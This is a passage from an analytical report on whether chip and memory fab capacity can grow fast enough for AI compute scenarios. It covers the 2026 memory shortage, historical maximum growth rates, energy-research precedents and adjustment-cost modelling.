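| SK Hynix, M15X, Cheongju | Adding tools | 10,000 wafers a month in 2025, up to 70,000 more during 2026 |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin fab | Building due for completion in February 2027 | 150,000 wafers a month planned to start in 2027, another 150,000 later |
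| Samsung, P5, Pyeongtaek | Building due for completion in the first half of 2027 | Mass production in late 2028 |
| Micron, first new Idaho fab | Under construction | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Existing fab, bought from Powerchip in March 2026 | Significant shipments from fiscal 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore (flash) | Started in early 2026 | First wafers in the second half of 2028 |

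The delay is clearest at the Singapore fab, which Micron decided to build after demand had surged and which needs about two and a half years to produce a first wafer. Buying a finished fab shortens the delay but does not remove it. The Tongluo site already has a clean room, but Micron's fiscal 2028 does not begin until September 2027, about a year and a half after the purchase.

SEMI's figures look low beside these plans. The first half of SK Hynix's Yongin fab would add 150,000 wafers a month, more than the 100,000 that SEMI expects the whole world to add in 2027. SEMI may assume that the tools will be installed later than SK Hynix plans, or that conversions elsewhere will reduce the number of wafers. In February, a SEMI director forecast that DRAM capacity would grow 4.8% a year, to about 2 million wafers a month in 2030. That is roughly 0.4 million more than in 2025, and M15X and Yongin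 together would add nearly that much. SEMI has since raised its memory outlook.

Growth could therefore speed up sharply once the buildings are ready. SK Securities, a Korean broker, expects Samsung and SK Hynix each to have clean-room space for another 150,000 wafers a month in 2027. If they filled this space within a year, world 300 mm memory capacity would rise by about 7%. If they used it only for DRAM, DRAM capacity would rise by about 18%, slightly more than the highest twelve-month growth rate in the SICAS series for the world industry.

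Spending plans have already jumped. In autumn 2025, Micron planned to spend $18 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Earnings call transcript*, a summary of its results call. By March 2026, it had raised that to more than $25 billion. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that in late September Micron said it would spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half. That is nearly three times the annual rate it had planned a year earlier. SK Hynix also expects to spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion) in its chip division in 2026.

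### The case for physical limits

DRAM prices began rising sharply in late 2025, and a fab begun then would produce its first wafers in 2027 or 2028, too late to relieve the shortage by the end of 2026. Until then, producers can add wafer capacity only where they already have clean-room space. Micron, SK Securities and an unnamed industry source in the Korean report all name clean rooms as the main constraint.

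Memory makers' behavior is consistent with a shortage of clean-room space. Micron expects its construction spending to grow faster than its equipment spending in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, which would make little sense if it already had empty clean rooms. Some producers are converting clean-room space from flash to DRAM, although flash is also scarce. Samsung has brought tens of thousands of workers to its P5 fab, but this has shortened the schedule by only about six months.

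Micron told analysts in June that four things slow new fabs: long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and other regulation, and the need for more energy infrastructure. Tools seem to be a weaker constraint for now, given the 45% rise in equipment makers' billings. That could change in 2027, when several large memory buildings will need tools at the same time as TSMC's new fabs.

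SK Hynix goes further and argues that more investment and more fabs do not mean more supply, because HBM and newer processes use more resources per bit. This is reasonable as a description of how much output a given investment buys, but it cannot be literally true of a fab with space for 300,000 wafers a month. The company was also responding to investors worried about a glut.

### The case for caution

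Fortune (2026) describes the usual cycle in memory: high prices lead manufacturers to overinvest, the new supply makes prices collapse, and manufacturers cut back until the next shortage. The 2023 downturn made them more cautious. Samsung delayed P5 during the downturn and resumed construction only in 2026. Clean rooms are scarce today partly because producers chose not to build them in 2022–2024.

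A simple calculation suggests how much that choice reduced capacity. Suppose memory capacity grew by 4% a year from 2022 to 2026, as SEMI forecast, and reached 4.1 million wafers a month. At 8% a year, it would have reached 4.8 million, or 16% more. The extra supply would have lowered prices considerably, but it would have fallen far short of demand at twice the level of supply, even if a good part of that demand is inflated. Producers also had little reason in 2023 to expect such demand.

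Signs of caution in 2026 are more ambiguous. Micron says it invests "in a disciplined manner" and will adjust its supply plans to the market. Its March increase in planned spending overshadowed an otherwise strong forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026), because analysts had expected only $22.4 billion. Investors' dislike of higher spending gives managers a reason to limit it.

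The companies are also earning far more than they invest. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, more than Samsung's chip investment for the whole year. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in its latest quarter (Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026)), and from December it intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. In August, SK Hynix announced a plan to buy back and cancel about 40 trillion won of its shares. The companies can therefore afford to build more, but they may have already started every fab they can staff and supply.

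The long-term contracts are better evidence that fear of a glut has restrained investment. Micron had signed 26 by late September. Most run for five years and are "take-or-pay", meaning customers must pay for the agreed volumes even if they no longer want them. Customers have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits, and the largest contracts set a minimum price. Micron's chief financial officer attributed the higher spending to the visibility into demand that these contracts give and to the long time a new fab takes. If guaranteed demand led Micron to spend more, uncertainty about demand must have held it back before.

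Some reports suggest that producers are withholding chips as well as building cautiously. Han (2026) writes in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments" and that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. A fall of that size in total output is implausible, since SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027. The sources more likely mean the supply left for module makers and other small buyers after large contract customers take their share.

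Physical limits explain most of the slow growth in wafer capacity in 2026 and early 2027, because a new building takes longer than that to complete. Companies' caution after 2022 explains why so little clean-room space was ready when demand rose. Capacity from 2028 will depend mostly on decisions companies are making now, and the near-tripling of Micron's spending rate suggests that they have become much less cautious.

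### Evidence that would separate them

Samsung's quarterly report of 16 November puts utilisation of its memory lines at 100.0% of available hours, but Sean (2026), in *Hours Full, Spare Bits Blank*, points out that the company equates capacity with packaged output. The figure therefore does not show how many more bits the same lines could make. In late 1994, DRAM makers could have produced about a third more bits from the same wafers, and a measure based on hours would not have shown this.

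Stocks of finished chips are more informative, because withheld chips would add to a producer's inventory. Micron's inventory rose by less than 1% in the quarter it reported in March, and its DRAM stocks were especially low. This is evidence that Micron was not withholding chips early in the shortage. Inventory figures from Samsung and SK Hynix for late 2026 would test Han's report directly.

Another test is to compare how fast large and small producers are expanding. Samsung has 38% of world DRAM revenue, so if it adds enough output to lower prices, it bears more than a third of the industry's loss, while a producer with 3% of the market bears almost none. If producers are holding back by choice, small ones should be expanding much faster than large ones wherever they can get the same tools and buildings. If they are all short of clean rooms, size should make little difference. Chinese producers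 complicate the comparison, because state funding raises their growth and export controls limit their access to tools.

Tool delivery times would also help show whether producers are limiting their orders. If memory prices stay high, long queues at toolmakers mean that producers are ordering as much as they can get, while short queues would mean that they are choosing not to order.

The Korean fabs should provide the clearest evidence in 2027 and 2028 of whether physical limits or company decisions are slowing growth. Samsung and SK Hynix will have finished clean rooms for about 300,000 more wafers a month by then, so lack of space will no longer explain slow growth. The earlier limit was physical if they fill that space within a year or so. If much of it stays empty while prices remain near today's level and tools are available, they are choosing to hold back.

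## Using past maxima as ceilings for AI scenarios

The table lists the highest growth rates on record, against which AI scenarios can be tested. Starting sizes are converted to 300 mm wafers a month.

| Scope | What grew | Period | Starting size (300 mm wafers a month) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | All integrated circuit capacity | 1 year, 2006–2007 | 3.5 million | 15.7% |
| World | All integrated circuit capacity | 3 years, 2004–2007 | 2.8 million | 13.0% |
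| World | All integrated circuit capacity | 5 years, 2003–2008 | 2.4 million | 11.5% |
| World | 300 mm capacity alone | 1 year, 2007–2008 | 1.04 million | 57% |
| World | Output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 1 year, 2024–2025 | 210,000 | 53% |
| Japan | All capacity, estimated from spending | 4 years, 1981–1984 | unknown | about 25% |
| Korea | All capacity, estimated from spending | 5 years, 1989–1994 | unknown, perhaps 5% of the world | 20–40% |
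| China | All capacity | 1 year, 2020 | about 1.9 million | 21% |
| China | All capacity, partly forecast | 10 years, 2015–2025 | 1.0 million | 16% |
| TSMC | All capacity | 1 year, 2009–2010 | 375,000 | 21–25% |
| TSMC | All capacity | 8 years, 2010–2018 | 420,000 | 11.5% |
| TSMC | 3 nm capacity, partly forecast | 3 years, 2023–2026 | 60,000 | 44% |
| TSMC | CoWoS packaging, partly forecast | 3 years, 2023–2026 | 14,500 | 108% |

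The 53% growth in 3 nm and 5 nm wafers is in output, and capacity grew more slowly. Epoch AI estimates output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed wafer price and adding a share for other manufacturers. Its quarterly figures sum to 2.50 million wafers in 2024 and 3.83 million in 2025. TSMC had idle lines in 2024, so part of the increase came from using them. The method also assumes a fixed price, so it would count any price increase as extra wafers.

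### Choosing the rate that fits a claim

A scenario's claim should be compared with a row that has the same unit, a similar starting size and at least the same duration. Dean forecasts that after 2027, wafer limits will slow growth in AI chip production to about 25% a year, which is a claim about leading-edge wafers over several years. The world industry as a whole has never grown nearly that fast in the available figures. TSMC's 3 nm process exceeded that rate for three years, but from a base of only 60,000 wafers a month. Output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together was about 320,000 a month in 2025, so the most relevant three-year maximum is probably between 13% and 44%, a wide range that includes Dean's 25%.

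A scenario with a very high growth rate can be feasible if it starts from a small base. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) projects the footprint of AI video services to 2030. In its reference scenario, the fleet of processors grows 44-fold in four years, from 72,600 GPUs to about 3.2 million. That is 158% a year, which is above every multiyear rate in the table. But if a wafer yields about 30 working GPUs, a rough figure for processors made of two very large dies, the whole 2030 fleet takes only a little over 100,000 wafers. Four chip designers used about four times as many in 2025 alone. Even the study's most extreme scenario, with 14.9 million GPUs, needs only about 500,000 wafers spread over several years. Coignion and colleagues say that their model leaves out supply constraints, but for wafers this hardly matters unless every other use of AI grows at the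 same rate.

The opposite mistake is to apply a product's growth rate, such as the yearly doubling of CoWoS capacity, to all leading-edge fabs.

### The precedent in energy research

Energy researchers have tested climate scenarios against past growth for more than a decade. These scenarios assume that low-carbon power will expand quickly, and the researchers check whether any technology has ever expanded that fast.

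Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, compared eight technologies of the twentieth century, among them refineries, nuclear plants, cars and jet aircraft, with eight scenarios from a widely used energy model. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each technology's cumulative capacity *y*:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}, \qquad \Delta t = \frac{\ln 81}{b}$$

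Here *K* is the final size, *b* sets the steepness, *t*₀ is the moment of fastest growth, and Δ*t* is the number of years the technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final size. After adjusting *K* for the size of the energy system, they found that each extra decade of growth went with a final size about 4.5 times as large. Analysts can use this relationship to judge a scenario by how much growth it assumes and for how long, without relying on a single maximum rate.

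Technologies grew more slowly in the scenarios than they had historically. Nuclear power had taken 19 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final size worldwide, but took more than 85 in the scenarios. One explanation is that the modellers had capped growth in the model using past trends, and these caps were too tight over a century. The result is uncertain because there were few historical cases, and the match was closer when the comparison included only power plants. The historical set also excluded technologies that were still growing exponentially, such as solar panels.

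*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) measured the largest yearly addition each country had achieved, as a share of its total electricity supply. The typical maximum was 0.8% a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, the whole world exceeds 1.3% for wind and 1.4% for solar. Countries that started later had not reached higher maxima than the pioneers, so there was no sign that experience elsewhere would raise the ceiling.

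That measure depends on identifying the maximum correctly. The analysis assumes that growth in each country follows an S-curve, which has one steepest point, as The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* explains. Three of the same researchers later contributed to *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, which weakens this assumption. It finds that growth often comes in several pulses, usually after a change of policy. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, wind or solar power grew faster after its first apparent peak than before.

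They also checked how well simple curves would have predicted the world's electricity supply in 2023 from data up to 2015.

| Method | Onshore wind, share of world electricity in 2023 | Solar, share of world electricity in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| The study's own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

A logistic forecast extends a pause in growth into a permanent slowdown, while an exponential forecast includes no slowdown at all. For solar, the logistic forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the exponential forecast was too high by a factor of more than two. The study's own model did much better, although its designers knew the outcome when they built it. The International Energy Agency's scenarios also consistently underestimated solar growth, according to *Beyond 2050* (2025).

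The choice of historical comparison can affect a growth forecast more than the choice of curve. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) examines how fast the world could build electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity. Using the early growth of wind and solar power, which averaged 50% a year in the European Union, the researchers gave the EU a 0.2% chance of reaching its 2030 target. The chance rose to 49% when they used growth rates averaging 126% a year, drawn from emergency programmes and very fast market successes such as American aircraft production in the Second World War, French nuclear plants and smartphones. Excluding Covid vaccinations, which they treated as an outlier, only the wartime programmes grew by more than 100% a year.

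The history of chipmaking includes nothing like a wartime programme. Chipmakers in Japan, Korea and China all had state support or owners willing to wait for profits, but they were making chips to sell, and no government took over its economy's engineers and materials for them. The maxima in the table are therefore ceilings for commercial and subsidised growth, and are probably too low for a government that treated chip production as an emergency.

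### Three sources of growth in AI chip output

Energy researchers can usually compare megawatts with megawatts. For AI chips there is an extra step, because the amount of computing power that chipmakers produce in a year can grow without any growth in wafers. The growth splits into three factors:

$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} = \frac{W_1}{W_0} \times \frac{s_1}{s_0} \times \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The computing power of the AI chips made in a year is the number of leading-edge wafers multiplied by the share of them used for AI and by the computing power chipmakers get from each wafer. The maxima in the table limit only the number of wafers. AI's share can grow very fast, but only up to 100%. Computing power per wafer depends on chip design and process technology, and the historical data on factories give no ceiling for it.

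Estimates of how fast chips improve are around 30–40% a year, though they measure slightly different things. Dean assumes that chips become 35% more efficient each year. According to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, or about 41% a year. Performance per dollar also depends on prices and profit margins, so it can rise faster or slower than performance per wafer. The calculations below use 30%.

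### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's output of 3–5 nm logic wafers in 2025, but more than 90% of CoWoS packaging and more than 90% of HBM by value. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip production that year, while leading-edge fabs made plenty of other wafers that could in principle have gone to AI.

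The 12% is the ratio of two estimates, the wafers AI used and the total supply. Epoch AI estimated total supply with the revenue method described above. It counted wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025, because a logic die leaves the fab weeks before the finished chip ships, and got 3.2–3.5 million. To estimate the wafers AI used, it divided the four companies' sales revenue by estimated selling prices to get the number of chips, added unsold stock for Nvidia and AMD, and converted chips to wafers using die sizes and yields. Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI drew each one at random from a plausible range many times and took the median result.

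The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate covers only four designers and leaves out Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a projection of 688,000 wafers for all AI processors, or about 20% of Epoch AI's supply figure, although some of those wafers may use older processes. Epoch AI's wafer counts for TSMC's 3 nm process are also 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's, and if total supply is too high, the estimated share is too low.

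AI's share has already risen a great deal since 2025. AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, according to The Decoder. The 3 nm process made up 37% of all 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. If that proportion still held, AI's 3 nm wafers alone would be 22% of that total, before counting AI chips made on the 5 nm family of processes, such as Nvidia's large Blackwell processors. The Decoder's figure may cover more kinds of AI chip than Epoch AI's, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but AI has still used up a good part of the room it had in 2025 to increase its share.

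### A tenfold rise in three years

Suppose a scenario has the yearly output of AI computing power rising tenfold between 2025 and 2028. With performance per wafer growing by 30% a year and AI's share rising from 12% to 60%, no extra wafers are necessary:

$$1.3^3 \times \frac{60\%}{12\%} = 2.2 \times 5 \approx 11$$

A second tenfold rise, from 2028 to 2031, is a very different matter. If AI's share stays at 60%, wafers have to supply everything that better chips do not:

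$$\left(\frac{10}{1.3^3}\right)^{1/3} - 1 = 4.55^{1/3} - 1 \approx 66\%$$

Leading-edge wafer output would have to grow by 66% a year for three years. In the table, only CoWoS packaging grew faster. The highest growth in wafer capacity was 57%, for 300 mm lines in a single year. So two scenarios with the same growth in computing power can differ in whether they require wafer output to grow faster than it ever has, depending on how much capacity can still be reallocated when they begin.

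The next table shows how much yearly growth in wafers a tenfold rise in three years requires under different assumptions.

| Change in AI's share | Performance per wafer +15% a year | +30% a year | +50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 60% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% to 60% | 30% | 15% | none |
| 60% to 86% | 66% | 47% | 27% |
| No change | 87% | 66% | 44% |

The wafer growth required depends heavily on AI's starting share. If AI already had 20% of wafers in 2025, as the higher count suggests, the first tenfold rise would need wafer growth of 15% a year instead of none. Single processes have grown much faster than that, but it is close to the best year on record for the whole industry.

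Even the case with no extra wafers needs other factories to grow quickly, because AI had already taken nearly all CoWoS and HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers and about 540,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. If AI took 60% of that year's logic output, or 2.3 million wafers, it would need about 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the same ratio of CoWoS to logic wafers. TSMC reportedly plans to reach that capacity by the end of 2028, so packaging is roughly on schedule for the first tenfold rise, perhaps a few months late.

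HBM supply would also have to grow fivefold in three years, or 71% a year, if each processor kept the same amount of memory. By Micron's estimates, the HBM market nearly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but dollar figures are a poor guide to volume when prices change. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, though ordinary DRAM was already scarce in 2026. A shortage of memory may therefore stop the first tenfold rise before a shortage of logic wafers does.

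The second tenfold rise looks less extreme when additions are measured as a share of the whole system, as Cherp and colleagues do. Output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers would go from 3.8 million to 17.4 million a year. The extra 13.6 million wafers equal about 8% of the world's wafer capacity at the end of 2024, or 2.7 percentage points a year. China alone has recently been adding 3.9 points a year, so by this measure the world already builds enough new wafer capacity.

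But most of China's new capacity is for older chips, and leading-edge capacity costs far more per wafer. The expansion would cost $500 billion at TSMC's 2021–2025 average of about $37,000 per wafer of yearly capacity, or about $900 billion at the price of the first Arizona fabs. Spread over three years, that is $170–300 billion a year, three to five times TSMC's record budget for 2026. The second rise looks impossible as a percentage rate but routine as a share of world capacity. Cost is the most informative of the three measures because it reflects how many scarce machines each wafer needs.

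### The case that past rates bind

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, treat chip production as one of ten hurdles to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate a 46% chance that the world will scale up chip and power production enough by 2043, assuming the earlier hurdles have been cleared. This estimate already assumes that a world close to such AI would build fabs and power plants far faster than the world does today.

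Their answer depends mostly on how many wafers such AI would need. They write that about 100,000 would be easy and about a billion nearly impossible. The chip record supports both claims. In 2025, the four big designers used 100,000 leading-edge wafers about every three months. If AI chips last five years, every wafer at 7 nm and below goes to AI, and production starts from the 2025 level of 982,000 wafers a month, output would have to grow by about 20% a year for 17 years to have a billion wafers' worth of chips in service at the start of 2043. By 2042 it would reach 280 million wafers a year, well above the capacity of all the world's fabs at the end of 2024. The fastest growth in the table to last a decade is China's, at 16% a year.

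Ten million wafers, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, would be less than a year's output at 7 nm and below. Historical growth rates are therefore no obstacle over most of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider. They list computing needs as the largest source of uncertainty in this step, ahead of help from AI and construction time.

Pilz and Heim (2023) made a similar argument about data centres in *Compute at Scale*. They thought global capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even with explosive demand for AI. The market was growing by about 10% a year at the time. They reasoned that data centres need many specialised parts, power grids were already full in several regions, and large sites were hard to find. Their limit applies to data centres of every kind, so AI capacity could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share, as it can with wafers.

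### The case that past rates can be exceeded

The main objection to using past maxima as ceilings is that they reflect how fast companies wanted to grow. For most of the industry's history, chipmakers built what they expected to sell, so growth of 6% a year over two decades reflects sales of phones and computers more than the speed of construction. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, relies on the same history when he predicts that demand will limit the number of AI systems more than supply will, because industry has supplied enough processors for half a century. This reasoning is sound over decades, but supply has repeatedly fallen short for a few years at a time, most recently in the memory shortage of 2026, which resulted from both physical limits and producers' earlier caution.

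Money limits expansion less than it once did. If Samsung's chip division kept earning its latest quarterly profit, it alone would make over $300 billion in a year, enough to pay for a year of the second tenfold expansion even at Arizona's prices. It is less clear whether toolmakers, builders and engineers could do all the work that money would pay for.

Construction time shows why that is hard. If capacity grows at a rate *g* and takes *L* years from order to output, then the capacity under construction, as a multiple of the capacity already running, must be

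$$(1 + g)^L - 1$$

With 7% growth and a three-year lead time, companies need about 0.2 units of capacity under construction for every unit in operation. With 66% growth they need 3.5, so most of the industry's fabs, tools and trained staff would not yet be generating revenue. Cutting the lead time to one year reduces the 3.5 to 0.7. Shortening construction therefore helps fast growth much more than slow growth. Korea's first DRAM makers reportedly built fabs in six months, so today's lead times are not fixed by the technology, although those fabs were far simpler.

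AI could shorten construction and relieve the shortage of skilled labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages of AI-driven industrial growth: AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories without people, and finally nanotechnology takes over production. They expect this growth to begin after AI has sped up its own development, and to be slower than that speed-up. The newsletter version, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, gives two reasons. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI software, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, and robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

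In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that such an economy could double about every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly an economy could reproduce its own equipment if labour were free. If chip fabs kept up, leading-edge wafer output would grow eightfold in three years, almost twice what the second tenfold rise requires.

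That condition is very uncertain. An industry can reproduce its equipment much more slowly than the average for the whole economy, and fabs are a likely example because their machines are so complex. The person who crossposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) to the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

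The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Free labour becomes relevant only once AI and robots can do the work, so a scenario can't rely on it to produce the chips needed to reach that point. Until then, the past maxima are good evidence if adjusted upward for stronger demand. They provide little evidence about later years, because every fast expansion in the table depended on human engineers and builders. Shiller adds that even if very capable AI arrived in 2027, physical infrastructure and supply chains would not change at once, so forecasts for 2030 might still hold.

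### Adjustment costs instead of a ceiling

Economic models can make fast growth expensive instead of setting a maximum rate. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, imposes adjustment costs on investment in computing power, which includes chips, fabs and data centres, and on investment in other capital. These costs represent the frictions of expanding production quickly. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in order to maximise consumption over time. The planner can build at any speed but gets less for each dollar when building faster, so the growth rate is a result of the model.

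Users can set the strength of these frictions, the physical limits on hardware efficiency, the returns to research, how well AI substitutes for human work, and how much computing power full automation takes. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore run the same model and see how much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about the speed of construction.

A common textbook form of adjustment cost, simpler than a full model, shows how this works. If *K* is existing capacity and *I* is the capacity added in a year, the surcharge on each unit is

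$$\text{surcharge} = \frac{\varphi}{2} \times \frac{I}{K}$$

where φ measures how strongly haste raises costs. The values of φ below are only illustrations.

| Capacity added in a year (I/K) | Surcharge if φ = 1 | Surcharge if φ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 18% |
| 13% | 7% | 33% |
| 66% | 33% | 165% |
| 100% | 50% | 250% |

With φ at 5, growth of 66% a year would make each unit cost 2.65 times the normal price, and the second tenfold rise could cost $2.4 trillion at Arizona's prices instead of $900 billion. A fixed ceiling of 16% would rule out growth that fast, but a planner who expected AI to add much more than $2.4 trillion to the world's output would pay for it.

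Wilson and colleagues tested an energy model that had fixed caps, then repeated the test with a second model, REMIND, which uses adjustment costs instead. The results were broadly the same, except that solar power fitted the historical pattern in REMIND. Replacing a cap with a cost thus makes a model more flexible, but modellers still have to choose the size of the cost.

The chip record gives conflicting evidence about φ. TSMC doubled its rate of capacity growth in 2021–2022 without paying more per added wafer, which suggests almost no surcharge at those speeds. But in the memory shortage of 2026, a 10% rise in price brought only about 1.4% more output. A single value of φ can't represent both cases, largely because companies had different amounts of notice. A company that plans years ahead can double its building programme at a normal price, but it can add very little capacity within six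 months of learning of a shortage, whatever the price.

This matters for *GATE* because the planner in its basic version has perfect foresight and can start building long before demand arrives. Memory makers did not build ahead after 2022 and were short of clean rooms when demand rose. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do and lets them learn as they go, and the model's designers expect this uncertainty to lower investment. A scenario that bases its adjustment costs on orderly expansions and also assumes perfect foresight will tend to show chips arriving too early.
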